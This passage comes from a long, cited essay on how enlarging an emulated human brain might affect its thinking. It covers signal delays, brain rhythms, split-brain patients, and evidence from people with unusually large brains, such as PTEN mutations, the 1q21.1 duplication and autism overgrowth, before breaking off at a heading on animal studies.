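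Sparse and modular wiring may be useful in itself. Puxeddu and colleagues point out that modules let groups of regions specialise and make the network more resistant to noise and injury. If every region had strong links to every other, a disturbance in one could spread everywhere. Extra links can also make a neuron fire too often. This will happen if a neuron that fires at a fixed threshold suddenly goes from 5,000 inputs to 10,000 of the same strength. Halving the strength of every input would restore its average activity, but it would also halve the influence of each original signal, including those that carry memories.

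Mota and colleagues concluded that brains don't minimise their white matter, which also weakens the case for more links. If brains use more wire than they need to, saving wire is less likely to be the only reason their connections are sparse.

Scans of existing brains can't show whether limits on wiring or the usefulness of modules explains the cortex's layout, because both would produce compact clusters with few links between them. Researchers could test this directly by copying an emulation, adding long-range links to one copy without adding neurons, giving both copies time to adapt, and comparing them on the same problems.

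Adding a small number of links between modules seems more promising than increasing connections throughout the cortex. In a ring of 1,000 units, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours, a signal needs about 50 steps on average to travel between two units. A few dozen random shortcuts reduce this to a small fraction and leave nearly all the local links unchanged. An enlarged cortex might therefore stay well integrated with far fewer new links than full connection would require, provided that the operators, or the emulation's own learning, could find useful places for them.

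## Signal delays, brain rhythms and the two hemispheres

Shortcuts reduce the number of steps a signal needs to cross a large cortex, but each step still takes time. The conduction delay of a nerve fibre is its length divided by the speed of the signal. Fibres are longer in a bigger brain, so signals arrive later unless the fibres also conduct faster. An emulation's operators could choose any delays, but the original circuits are adapted to the delays of the original brain.

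### What makes a fibre fast

Signal speed depends mainly on a fibre's thickness and on whether it has an insulating sheath of myelin. Speed rises with the square root of diameter in a bare fibre but in direct proportion to diameter in an insulated one (Desai-Chowdhry, Brummer and Savage, 2022, *How axon and dendrite branching are guided*). If a fibre becomes four times as thick, signals travel twice as fast without insulation and four times as fast with it.

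In animals, researchers can measure the delay by stimulating an axon electrically and timing the pulse's arrival near the cell body, as BioNumbers' *Values for axonal conduction times and velocities for select axonal pathways* describes. For people, they usually estimate speed from the thickness of fibres in donated brains. In *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) used software to measure nearly 400,000 insulated fibres from five donors. The table combines their estimates with animal measurements that Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) collected in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*.

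| Fibre | Axon diameter | Speed | Time to cover 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest fibres between cortical areas, rabbit | – | 0.21 to 0.4 m/s | 250 to 476 ms |
| Typical short fibre between neighbouring areas, human | 0.61 μm | 2.7 m/s (estimated) | 37 ms |
| Typical fibre between the hemispheres, human | 0.76 μm | 3.4 m/s (estimated) | 29 ms |
| Fastest cortical fibres, monkey | – | 27 m/s | 4 ms |
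| Thick fibre in a limb nerve, cat | 10 μm | about 50 m/s | 2 ms |

Long human fibres are about 25% thicker than short ones, but the speed this adds is far too small to make up for their extra length. Ruthig and colleagues calculate that a signal takes about 15 ms to travel the 4 cm between the areas for movement and touch. At the typical speed for fibres between the hemispheres, a signal takes 35 ms to travel 12 cm.

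### A few fast fibres among many slow ones

In 2008 Samuel Wang and colleagues compared fibres across mammals and concluded that the thickest fibres are thicker in larger brains, so the fastest signals cross the cortex in 1 to 5 ms whatever the brain's size. Liewald and colleagues looked for such fibres in three human brains. Average diameters were below 1 μm in nearly every sample, but the thickest fibre measured 9 μm. A signal would have to travel at 30 m/s to cover 15 cm in 5 ms, and they think a fibre that thick could carry signals at that speed. A signal in a typical fibre would take about 44 ms to cover the same distance.

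A larger brain can't avoid longer signal delays by thickening all its fibres. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, show why with a simple model. Suppose each of N neurons sends out one fibre of length L and diameter D. The fibres fill a volume of roughly N × L × D². If L is about the width of the brain, the volume is also roughly L³, so L is roughly √N × D. Thicker fibres therefore widen the brain in the same proportion as they speed up signals, and the delay depends only on √N. The delay is about 20 ms for 10 billion neurons, and doubling the number of neurons makes it 41% longer. The model is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, but it explains why thickening just a few fibres does help, because they add very little to the brain's volume.

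Typical delays have grown during primate evolution, even if the shortest have not. Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates*, estimate that delays between the hemispheres doubled from macaques to humans and that their range roughly tripled. They also found that the fibres linking the two hemispheres' prefrontal areas are thinner, and therefore slower, than those linking areas for movement, touch and vision, so planning and reasoning may depend on some of the slower links.

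Signal delays between the hemispheres measured in living people fall between those of the fastest fibres and those of typical fibres. *Measurement of ultra‐fast signal progression related to face processing by 7T fMRI* reports a delay of 17.4 ms (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 26.3) from the left face-recognition area to the right one. *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance* reports delays in left-handed volunteers of about 9 ms at electrodes over the middle of the head and 22 ms further back. *Spatiotemporal integration of tactile information in human somatosensory cortex* reports that the cortex on the same side as a touch responded 10.7 ms later than the cortex on the opposite side. These times include delays at synapses as well as along fibres, so the first signals to have a measurable effect probably travel on faster fibres than average.

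### Rhythms

Large groups of neurons often fire in waves, and researchers classify these rhythms by the number of cycles per second (Hz). The neurons are easier to excite during part of each cycle, so two regions can communicate best when signals from one arrive during that part of the other's cycle.

The frequencies of most brain rhythms hardly change with brain size. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, found nearly the same set of rhythms in all the mammals they reviewed, although brain volume varies 17,000-fold. Other bodily rhythms generally do change with size. A mouse breathes about 100 times a minute, while a large aquatic mammal may breathe once in two minutes. Buzsáki and colleagues argue that brain rhythms have to stay constant because other biological timings do, including how long a neuron can add up its inputs, the time limits on learning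 at synapses, and how fast muscles contract.

The main exception is theta, a rhythm of the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories. Theta runs at 6 to 10 Hz in rodents, 4 to 6 Hz in carnivores and 1 to 4 Hz in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that theta slowed because growth lengthened the signal delays inside the hippocampus. In their account, most of the cortex grew by adding modules, but the hippocampus is effectively a single module whose neurons connect across long distances. If they are right, widening a densely connected circuit in an emulated brain could slow it down, while adding separate modules might leave the existing rhythms unchanged.

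The effect of a signal delay depends on the rhythm's frequency. A 40 Hz cycle lasts 25 ms, so an extra 10 ms shifts a signal by 10/25 of a cycle, or 144 degrees, which is most of the way to the opposite phase at 180 degrees. An 8 Hz cycle lasts 125 ms, so the same delay shifts the signal by only 29 degrees. Late signals from new tissue would therefore disturb fast rhythms at much shorter delays than slow ones.

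Brain regions can sometimes synchronise despite signal delays. Buzsáki and colleagues cite simulations in which groups of neurons synchronised even when the signals between them had different delays, provided that at least three groups were connected in both directions and had similar natural frequencies. But the regions need to be connected. In cats whose corpus callosum had been cut, and in mice born without one, the slow waves in the two hemispheres were largely independent.

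Some diseases may show what happens when signal timing goes wrong. Multiple sclerosis strips the insulation from nerve fibres, which slows their signals, and Buzsáki and colleagues suspect that this slowing causes some of patients' reversible problems with thinking. The disease also destroys fibres, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from delay. People with schizophrenia have weaker fast rhythms and poorer synchrony, along with fragmented perception, poor working memory and hallucinations. But they also have changes in inhibitory neurons and receptors, so their symptoms aren't good evidence about delays in particular. Still, both conditions make disordered cognition a reasonable worry if an enlargement disrupts timing across the whole brain.

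### Learned timing

Many synapses change according to the order in which two neurons fire. Typically, a synapse gets stronger if its signal arrives up to about 20 ms before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly afterwards. This strengthens synapses that may have helped cause the firing and weakens those whose signals came too late to contribute.

A small change in signal delay can determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. If a signal usually arrives 5 ms before the receiving neuron fires, the synapse gets stronger. Adding 10 ms to the delay makes the signal arrive 5 ms after the neuron fires, so the same experience weakens the synapse. An emulation with altered delays might work fairly well at first and then gradually lose what it had learned.

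Delays can also store information. Suppose three neurons fire at 0, 10 and 20 ms, and their fibres to a fourth neuron have delays of 30, 20 and 10 ms. All three signals arrive at 30 ms and together make the fourth neuron fire, so it detects that sequence. If the delays were all zero, the signals would arrive 10 ms apart and might have no effect. Liewald and colleagues suggest that slow fibres could be an advantage in large brains, because a wider range of delays lets single neurons recognise longer patterns, such as those that distinguish the sounds *b* and *p*. Nobody has shown that human brains store much information this way, but if they do, an emulation's delays hold part of what the person has learned.

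### Do slow links make the hemispheres specialise?

In most people the left hemisphere is more involved in speech, and the right is more involved in recognising faces. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), James Ringo and colleagues proposed that the hemispheres specialise because tasks that need fast and detailed computation are better done on one side, where signals have less far to travel. They calculated that an average insulated fibre between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, has a one-way delay of more than 25 ms. Three exchanges between the hemispheres would therefore take at least 75 ms, compared with about 22 ms for three exchanges between neurons 2 cm apart in one hemisphere, at the speed of a typical short fibre.

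If that is why hemispheres specialise, larger brains should be more asymmetrical. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested this in 28 species, using hand or paw preference to measure asymmetry. They predicted in advance that species with heavier brains would have fewer individuals with no preference, more left-handers and more right-handers, and made the same three predictions for species with more neurons. Only the two predictions about right-handers held. Larger-brained species had fewer left-handers, and the share of animals with no preference, about 30% overall, did not depend on brain size. Brain mass and neuron number were almost perfectly correlated (0.989), so the six predictions were effectively three, of which one held.

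That is weak evidence against the conjecture. Reaching for food with one paw may not require rapid exchanges between hemispheres, and the sample included marsupials, which have no corpus callosum. Speech would be a better test, but no other species has it. Two findings support the conjecture, though both have other possible explanations. The left hemisphere often does better than the right at tasks that need exact timing, and among the people Hänggi and colleagues scanned, those with larger brains had, on average, proportionally fewer links between the hemispheres.

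Researchers also disagree about what the corpus callosum does. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* (Basu, Appukuttan and colleagues, 2022) describes two theories. One is that it mainly shares information between the hemispheres, so more connections should make them less specialised. The other predicts the opposite effect, because it holds that the corpus callosum mainly lets each hemisphere suppress activity in the other. We therefore can't predict with confidence what faster links between an emulation's hemispheres would do.

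If Ringo and colleagues are right, cortex that communicates slowly with the rest of the brain tends to take on self-contained work. That could suit an enlarged emulation, since a new region might learn to solve some problems by itself and send back only the answers. Such a region would be less useful for reasoning that needs constant exchanges with the old cortex.

### What split-brain patients can do

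Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which stops seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. These split-brain patients show how a person manages when the main link between two large parts of the cortex is gone.

Most split-brain patients seem remarkably normal in everyday life. The effects appear when an experimenter sends information to one hemisphere only. A word flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches the right hemisphere. The patient usually reports seeing nothing, because the left hemisphere controls speech, but can pick out the object the word names with the left hand. In an experiment in the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. The patient chose a picture of a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left.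 Asked why, the patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, and it made up a reason without apparent hesitation.

The separation is incomplete. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say or point to where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, though they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Deeper structures still connect the hemispheres, but more slowly. People take a few milliseconds longer to press a button after a flash of light if they use the hand on the opposite side from the flash. In split-brain patients the difference is often tens of milliseconds.

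So poor communication between large parts of the cortex can make a person act on information they can't report, and explain the action wrongly, without necessarily causing general confusion. An enlarged emulation with badly integrated new cortex might do the same, and its operators could miss the problem if they relied on asking it how it felt. The comparison is limited because each hemisphere of a split-brain patient had decades of experience before the operation, while new cortex would have none. Also, cut fibres deliver no signals, while slow ones deliver them at the wrong time, which could be worse.

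### Choosing delays for new tissue

Operators could calculate delays from simulated distance, as if the new tissue took up space. Doubling the cortex would lengthen distances by 26%, so a 25 ms delay would become about 31.5 ms. The extra 6.5 ms would shift a 40 Hz rhythm by 94 degrees and an 8 Hz rhythm by 19 degrees. If operators applied the longer delays only to the new links, the old circuits would keep their learned timing among themselves but receive late signals from the new tissue. Lengthening the delays on the old links as well would be much more dangerous, because it would change the order in which signals arrive at synapses throughout the brain. Distance-based delays make most sense for a larger brain grown from a simulated infancy, because it would learn with them from the start.

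Keeping signal delays at their present values seems safest for an adult emulation. A neuron added to an existing area could copy the delays of a neighbour with the same inputs and outputs, so its signals would arrive when the neighbour's do. Rhythms and learned timing should then change least. A wholly new area has no existing delays to copy, but operators could draw them from the range found in similar areas. Even copied delays wouldn't preserve timing exactly. A neuron with more inputs may reach its firing threshold sooner, and a signal that passes through an additional neuron is delayed by about a millisecond at the synapse, plus the time the neuron takes to fire.

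Removing the delays altogether could disrupt a brain that has already learned with them. Wen and Chklovskii assume that shorter delays make a brain more capable, because it can then carry out more steps in the time available, but after learning, a signal that arrives 25 ms early can be as disruptive as one that arrives 25 ms late. At 40 Hz, 25 ms is exactly one cycle, so the rhythm itself might not suffer, but cutting a 10 ms delay to zero would again shift it by 144 degrees. Neurons that detect sequences would stop recognising the ones they had learned. Without any delays, large parts of the cortex might also fire together too easily, as they do in a seizure. Removing delays only within a small patch of new cortex would be a milder change, since local delays are already only about a millisecond.

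The inputs to a neuron also have to be timed to match one another. In mice, Basu and colleagues found that fibres that excite neurons in the opposite hemisphere are thicker than those that inhibit them, but the inhibitory fibres have thicker myelin. In their simulation, signals on the two kinds of myelinated fibre arrived at almost the same time. If operators sped up the excitatory signals but not the inhibitory ones, the two would no longer arrive together.

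Living brains can adjust some of their signal delays, because the insulation of nerve fibres changes during learning. An emulation could use a similar rule to tune its new links gradually. Operators could also compare the emulation's rhythms after an enlargement with the person's original ones. According to Buzsáki and colleagues, recordings of certain rhythms during sleep can identify individuals with up to 90% accuracy. A large change in the person's pattern would be an early warning, though an unchanged pattern wouldn't prove that the person was thinking normally.

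### Delay returns at high speed

Designers can choose an emulation's signal delays freely only if the hardware carries signals fast enough. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it covers 100 metres in 0.5 microseconds. That delay is negligible for an emulation running at the speed of a living brain, but for one running a million times faster, it would be half a second of experienced time, about 20 times the delay that Ringo and colleagues calculated for the temporal lobes.

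Processors can wait for every message, but this slows the emulation. If they don't wait, signals arrive late and the emulation's thinking may change. The simulated delays help because the hardware only has to deliver each message before its simulated delay has passed. Two processors 100 metres apart can handle links with a 25 ms delay at up to 50,000 times natural speed, but with a 1 ms delay the limit is 2,000 times. Removing delays would therefore make an emulation harder to speed up, and would also disturb what it had learned.

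At a million times natural speed, a signal that takes 25 ms in the brain would have to arrive within 25 billionths of a second, enough time to travel through 5 metres of optical fibre. A 1 ms signal could travel only 20 centimetres. Switches and processors would use some of that time. With present equipment, the 20,000 processors that Schons estimates for a human-scale model would fill far more space than cables of these lengths could span. The Fudan model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so this limit is a long way off. A larger cortex needs more processors and longer cables, so an enlarged emulation would reach the limit at a lower speed than the original.

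## People whose brains grew unusually large

If slow signals and sparse wiring make large brains think badly, the people with the largest brains should show it. Some of them have epilepsy, intellectual disability or other neurological conditions. But doctors often find these people because something is wrong, and whatever made their brains grow may have changed other things too.

Doctors usually call a head macrocephalic if its circumference is more than 2 standard deviations above average for the person's age and sex, which is true of about one person in 44. Megalencephaly means the brain itself is unusually large. A person can have macrocephaly without megalencephaly, because excess fluid can also enlarge the head.

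### What makes a head large

A head can be large because the brain has more neurons, larger neurons or more white matter, or because fluid has built up in or around the brain. Only extra neurons resemble what operators would add to an emulation.

Excess fluid or swollen white matter can enlarge the head, but the problems that accompany these conditions are not evidence about the effects of extra neurons. *Continuous Intracranial Pressure Monitoring in Children with 'Benign' External Hydrocephalus* describes 36 children with too much fluid between the brain and the skull. Of these, 31 had large heads, half were late to reach motor milestones and 56% had language difficulties. These rates are probably higher than in most children with the condition, because 16 of the 36 were premature and doctors were worried enough to monitor the pressure in the children's skulls. *Identification in Chinese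 patients with GLIALCAM mutations of megalencephalic leukoencephalopathy* covers a disease in which the white matter swells, and reports that four of the five patients whom doctors followed lost some cognitive ability.

Many people with large heads come from large-headed families. Doctors call this benign familial macrocephaly, or familial megalencephaly if the brain itself is large. *A Study on Causes and Types of Abnormal Increase in Infants' Head Circumference* gives its share among large-headed infants as 20% to 59%, depending on the study. Normal development is part of what "benign" means, and doctors would look for another diagnosis in a large-headed child with an intellectual disability. We therefore can't use these families to prove that size is harmless or to estimate how often large brains work well.

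### Mutations in a growth pathway

The PI3K-AKT-MTOR pathway is a chain of proteins that signals cells to grow and divide, and the PTEN gene limits its activity. According to *PTEN Hamartoma Tumor Syndrome*, 80 to 100% of people with a faulty copy of PTEN have macrocephaly (an unusually large head). Most have normal intelligence, while 12 to 20% have an intellectual disability or delayed development.

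Cummings, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural and psychological features of PTEN mutations*, pooled 14 papers and estimated that about 25% of carriers have autism or some of its features (95% confidence interval 16 to 33%). The IQ figures they collected depend heavily on who took the tests. In one group of 25 people, nearly all with a confirmed mutation, IQ ranged from 80 to 135 and averaged 107. In the hospital records of 47 children and young adults, IQ ranged from 39 to 124, and 53% of them had autism. Among 17 carriers whose relatives had come to a clinic's attention first, only two had learning difficulties.

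One of the reviewed studies comes close to separating the effects of head size from the effects of its cause. It compared 17 autistic people who had PTEN mutations with 16 who had large heads but no such mutation. The PTEN group had lower IQs, slower processing and poorer working memory. If head size were responsible, the two groups should have been much more alike.

PTEN mutations also change the neurons themselves, so they are better evidence about the risk of excess excitability than about the effects of size. *Autistic phenotypes and genetic testing* reports that neurons without a working PTEN gene grow too many dendrites, axons and synapses. *PTEN Gene and Autism* adds that excitation and inhibition become unbalanced, and that much of the extra size is in the white matter, the cerebellum and the fluid-filled ventricles. Overactivity in the pathway can also disrupt pruning, the removal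 of surplus synapses during childhood. An operator who copied healthy neurons would not introduce these faults, but extra inputs could still make the old neurons fire too often.

Mutations elsewhere in the pathway can have more severe effects. *Germline pathogenic variant in PIK3CA leading to symmetrical overgrowth with marked macrocephaly* describes a 13-year-old boy whose head was 4.5 SD above average at birth. His IQ was 55, but he spoke fluently, read and wrote well, and had never had seizures or a diagnosis of autism. He scored low but did not show the confusion that the disordered-cognition prediction would suggest, though this is only one case.

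A related syndrome called MPPH combines a large brain with a malformed cortex that has too many small folds. GeneReviews, a clinical reference, reports intellectual disability in all patients, epilepsy in about half, and head circumferences 3 to 10 SD above average in older patients. An adult head 10 SD above average would be about 27% larger around, which implies roughly twice the usual volume, so people with brains near double the normal size may have existed. But nearly half of patients also have hydrocephalus, so part of that volume is fluid. The malformed cortex could also explain the epilepsy and disability by itself.

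### An extra copy of 1q21.1

A duplication on chromosome 1 is the best candidate for a condition that enlarges the brain by adding neurons. The duplicated region, 1q21.1, contains at least 12 protein-coding genes, including NOTCH2NL genes, which are found only in humans and prolong the production of cortical neurons before birth. About one person in 2,100 has an extra copy of the region, and about one in 3,400 is missing a copy (a deletion). Nobody has counted the neurons in either group.

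Raphael Bernier and colleagues examined 19 people with the duplication and 19 with the deletion in *Clinical Phenotype of the Recurrent 1q21.1 Copy Number Variation* (2015). They found most of them through clinical genetic testing or through relatives who had been tested. Both groups had poor motor skills and borderline cognitive functioning, which usually means an IQ of about 70 to 85. Large heads and autism were more common with the duplication. Individuals varied so much that Bernier told The Transmitter the expected pattern had not emerged (*Diverse features found for autism-linked chromosome changes*).

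Sønderby, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *1q21.1 distal copy number variants are associated with cerebral and cognitive alterations*, compared brain scans of 22 duplication carriers, 28 deletion carriers and 37,088 other people, most of them not recruited through clinics. Duplication carriers had 10% more space inside the skull than average, and deletion carriers had 17% less. Duplication carriers in UK Biobank did worse on two of seven cognitive tests. Their reactions were 0.23 SD slower, and their reasoning scores were 0.33 SD lower, or about 5 points on the IQ scale.

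The carriers' skulls were 0.9 SD larger than average, which alone would predict a gain of about 3 IQ points, given the ordinary correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. They therefore scored some 8 points lower than their brain size predicts. Sønderby and colleagues suggest that the usual link between size and intelligence may hold only within a narrow range. That seems unlikely to explain this result, because a 10% increase is no larger than the average difference between women and men. The deletion shrinks the brain but raises the risk of many of the same conditions, including schizophrenia, autism, epilepsy and intellectual disability. The simplest explanation is that having too many or too few copies disturbs development, and that brain size is one of the things it changes.

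However, the duplication may also upset the brain's proportions. Relative to skull size, carriers' hippocampus was 15% smaller than other people's, and their caudate, part of the basal ganglia, was 16% smaller. An emulation with an enlarged cortex and its original deeper structures would have a similar imbalance. Sønderby and colleagues found no sign that the smaller structures accounted for the lower scores, but only 4 to 13 carriers in each group had both a scan and test results, far too few to rule this out.

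The table compares the main conditions. A dash means that there is no reliable rate to give.

| Condition | Source of the extra size | Thinking and development | Autism | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign familial macrocephaly | Usually more brain tissue, of unknown make-up | Normal by definition | – | – |
| PTEN mutation | Larger cells, white matter, cerebellum and fluid | Normal in most; disability or delay in 12 to 20% | About 25%, including people with only some features | – |
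| MPPH | Overgrown and malformed brain, often with fluid | Intellectual disability in all | – | About 50% |
| 1q21.1 duplication | Probably more cortical neurons | Borderline in patients; slightly low in volunteers | Raised | Raised |

### Early overgrowth in autism

Some autistic children's brains grow unusually fast, and one study found extra neurons. Autism involves repetitive behaviour, narrow interests and difficulties with social communication. Many autistic people have average or high IQs, so autism isn't the same as disordered cognition.

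In 2017, Heather Hazlett and colleagues published brain scans of 106 infants who had an older autistic sibling. In the 15 who were diagnosed with autism at 24 months, the cortical surface had expanded unusually fast between 6 and 12 months. Their whole brains then grew too fast in the second year. Extra neurons could explain that order, because the area of the cortex depends largely on how many columns of neurons form before birth. *Evidence for dysregulation of axonal growth and guidance* explains that the excess might not show at birth because newborn neurons are small and enlarge the brain only as their cell bodies, dendrites and axons grow.

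In *Neuron number and size in prefrontal cortex of children with autism* (2011), Eric Courchesne and colleagues compared the brains of seven autistic boys and six other boys who had died between the ages of 2 and 16. Anatomists counted the neurons in two parts of the prefrontal cortex without knowing which brains came from autistic boys. The autistic boys had an average of 1.94 billion neurons in these parts, 67% more than the other boys' average of 1.16 billion. They had 79% more in the upper and outer part and 29% more in the part facing the midline.

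The autistic boys' brains weighed only 17.6% more than the norm for their age. Newswise's *small preliminary study finds abnormal number of neurons in brains of children* (2011) reports that an accompanying editorial called the relationship between neuron count and brain weight "complex". The excess of 0.8 billion neurons is about 5% of a 16-billion-neuron cortex, so even this result, the most direct evidence of extra neurons in people, may show a small enlargement of the cortex as a whole.

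Other researchers were cautious from the start. *Autism brains have too many neurons, study suggests* (Hughes, 2011) quotes Nicholas Lange, who helped oversee the tissue bank, as saying the samples ranged "from poor to acceptable". David Amaral doubted the premise that most autistic children have large brains. His team had scanned 114 autistic toddlers and found larger-than-normal brains in only about 10%.

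Wegiel, Flory and colleagues (2014), in *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions*, counted neurons in the brains of 14 autistic people and 14 others and found no general excess in the autistic group. The clearest difference in number was that the autistic people had 25% fewer Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. The researchers did not count neurons in the prefrontal cortex, so this is not a failed replication, but it does make a surplus throughout the brain unlikely. They had also found developmental abnormalities in 13 of the 14 autistic brains, including neurons that had migrated to the wrong place, which could disturb thinking regardless of the total number of neurons.

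The evidence from head measurements is disputed. Armin Raznahan and colleagues found that 83% of studies of head size in autism compared autistic children with published norms, and that these studies reported large heads more often than studies that recruited local children for comparison. If the norms are too low, ordinary children will seem to have large heads too. Low norms can't easily explain the excess brain weight in the 2011 study, because the brain weights of the six boys without autism were within 0.2% of the norm on average, though with a margin of error of about 9%.

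Estimates of how many autistic people have macrocephaly vary widely. *A Novel PTEN Frameshift Variant in a Child With Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives a range of 14 to 34%. *Specific Medical Conditions Are Associated with Unique Behavioral Profiles in Autism Spectrum Disorders* found 7.9%, compared with an expected 3%. Large heads therefore seem more common than usual among autistic people, but most autistic people don't have them.

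### Do autistic children with large brains do worse?

Amaral's group followed autistic boys whose brains were large for their height, about 15% of the boys in its study. In 2017 it reported that these boys had lower IQs on average than other autistic boys and made smaller gains as they grew. In later scans, the group found that the enlargement lasted until at least about age 12, although researchers had long thought that autistic children's brains return to ordinary size by adolescence. The group suspected earlier studies had missed this because few of their older participants had severe intellectual disability.

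This is some of the better evidence for the disordered-cognition prediction, since every boy in the comparison was autistic. But *Specific Medical Conditions* found almost no difference between 58 autistic children with large heads and 507 with ordinary ones. Their average scores were 82 and 79, and autism was equally severe in both groups. Head circumference is a cruder measure than brain volume relative to height, which might explain the disagreement. *Mode of Genetic Inheritance Modifies the Association of Head Circumference and Autism-Related Symptoms* found that, in families with autism, people with nonverbal IQs of 70 or below had heads 0.74 cm larger than people with IQs in between, and people at 110 or above had heads 0.35 cm larger. Averaging these groups together could hide both differences.

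Researchers have also grown organoids, tiny pieces of brain-like tissue, from the cells of autistic children. In 2024, Courchesne and colleagues reported that autistic toddlers' organoids grew about 40% larger than other toddlers', and that the children with the largest organoids had the most severe social difficulties. In 2023, Alexandre Jourdon and colleagues found too many of certain excitatory neurons in organoids from autistic boys with large heads, but too few in organoids from autistic boys with heads of ordinary size. So autism doesn't require an excess of neurons, though an excess may contribute to one form of it. Although organoids can show how neurons form, they can't show how a brain with more neurons would think.

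Genetic data give little support to the idea that a larger cortex causes autism. *Relationship between autism and brain cortex surface area* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used Mendelian randomisation on data from 18,381 autistic people and 27,969 others. It found no sign that a larger surface area in any region tested raised the risk of autism, but weak signs that genetic risk for autism enlarged three regions. The method relies on common variants with small effects, so it could miss an effect limited to a minority of children with much larger brains.

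### Efficiency in the brain's network

Overgrowth might do harm by weakening long-distance connections. A developing brain grows more connections than it keeps, and they compete to survive. In a brain that grows too fast, long connections use more energy and deliver signals later. Lewis, Theilmann and colleagues (2013), in *Network efficiency in autism spectrum disorder and its relation to brain overgrowth*, suspected that too many long connections are lost as a result.

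The researchers scanned 22 autistic men and 22 others, divided the cortex into 78 regions and estimated the length and strength of the connections between them. To calculate a region's global efficiency, they divided 1 by the length of the shortest route to each other region, counting weak connections as longer, and averaged the results. A region 5, 10 and 20 units from three others would have an efficiency of (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.12. Local efficiency applies a similar calculation to the region's immediate neighbours. They used skull volume as a measure of each brain's maximum size, since the skull doesn't shrink when the brain does.

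Men with larger skulls had less efficient networks, both locally and across most of the cortex. The autistic men's networks were also less efficient than those of the other men, in a similar pattern of regions. Lewis and colleagues concluded that early overgrowth may explain part of the difference.

The similarity between the patterns is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers reported cosine similarities of 0.98 for local efficiency and 0.96 for global efficiency, out of a maximum of 1. This measure is high whenever nearly all the values in both sets are negative, as they were here. Two unrelated sets of values that both average −2.5 with an SD of 0.5 would score about 0.96. The researchers also adjusted for current brain volume, so a man with a "larger" skull in their analysis had more space around his brain, which could reflect later shrinkage instead of early overgrowth.

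Even if we accept the result, it counts against the disordered-cognition prediction as much as for it. The link between skull size and efficiency was equally strong in the men without autism. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, so a modest loss of efficiency evidently doesn't disorder their thinking. Weak long-distance wiring can also occur without a large brain. *Deficit of corpus callosum axons, reduced axon diameter and decreased area* (Wegiel, Kaczmarski and colleagues, 2018) compared the corpus callosum in nine autistic people and nine others whose brains weighed about the same. The autistic people had 49% fewer medium-sized axons and 72% fewer thick ones.

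If Lewis and colleagues are right about the mechanism, an emulation grown from a simulated infancy could keep many of the links that an overgrown biological brain loses, because its operators could avoid the extra energy use and delay.

### Large heads outside the clinic

The best way to separate the effects of size from those of disease is to study large-headed people who weren't selected for being ill. Most large-headed people have no known syndrome. For example, even if everyone with a 1q21.1 duplication had a large head, they would make up only about 2% of people with macrocephaly.

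*Head circumference and intelligence, schooling, employment, and income* (Freire, Slater and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 115 studies, but only 21 met its minimum standards. Larger heads went with higher intelligence in 12 of the 16 acceptable studies of the general population, but the association seemed to fade at the top of the range. In one study of five-year-olds, IQ stopped rising with head circumference beyond 1 to 1.5 SD above average. In another study, each extra millimetre of head circumference at birth went with 0.47 more points on a test of infant development among babies with the smallest heads, but 0.38 fewer among those with the largest. The estimate for the largest heads comes from 128 babies, and its margin of error runs from a loss of 0.93 points to a gain of 0.18.

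This supports diminishing returns more than disordered cognition, and it is stronger evidence of flattening than adult brain scans have provided. However, head circumference measures brain size less accurately at the top of the range, where more heads contain extra fluid. That could flatten the curve even if extra brain tissue remained just as useful.

The largest study that Freire and colleagues describe followed 144,273 Swedish men from birth to military enrolment. Men whose head size at birth was above the 98th percentile had 32% higher odds of a low score on the intelligence test. If 5% of the other men scored that low, about 6.5% of the large-headed men would have done so. A disease that caused both a large head and a low score in one or two of every hundred large-headed men would be enough to explain the excess. The researchers did not adjust for any such disease or for family background.

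Rapid head growth in childhood doesn't seem harmful in itself either. In *Maternal dietary patterns, breastfeeding duration, and their association with child cognitive function*, 177 children whose heads grew faster than those of 511 others scored 3.4 IQ points higher at age ten, after adjustment for other influences. Vogelezang, Bradfield and colleagues, in *Genetics of early-life head circumference and genetic correlations*, studied 29,192 young children and found that genetic variants for a larger head overlap with those for higher intelligence, but found no overlap with those for adult psychiatric or neurological conditions. If ordinary enlargement tended to disorder the brain, some overlap with these conditions would be likely.

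*Head Circumference and Neurocognitive Outcomes* (Millichap, 2015) summarises a British study of 10,851 children, in which 93% of those with neurocognitive disorders had heads of normal size. The researchers concluded that extreme head size was a poor way to identify children with such disorders.

The evidence on healthy people with far larger brains is mainly anecdotal. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain reportedly weighed 2,012 grams, over 40% more than average. If the figure is right, someone with a brain that large was able to write *Fathers and Sons*, but a single famous case can't show how often such brains work well.

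A better study would scan a very large sample of adults, exclude those with excess fluid or known mutations, and test whether the people with the largest brains among those remaining think differently from everyone else. Even in a sample of 100,000, only about 135 people would have brains more than 3 standard deviations above average in size, and most of those would be only 25 to 30% larger than average.

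## Animals given extra cortex

Researchers have experimentally enlarged the cortex of mice, ferrets and marmosets. They can choose what causes the growth and compare the animals with others that developed normally, which they can't do with people whose brains grew unusually large. They nearly always intervened before birth, while the cortex was still producing neurons.

### How the cortex gets its neurons

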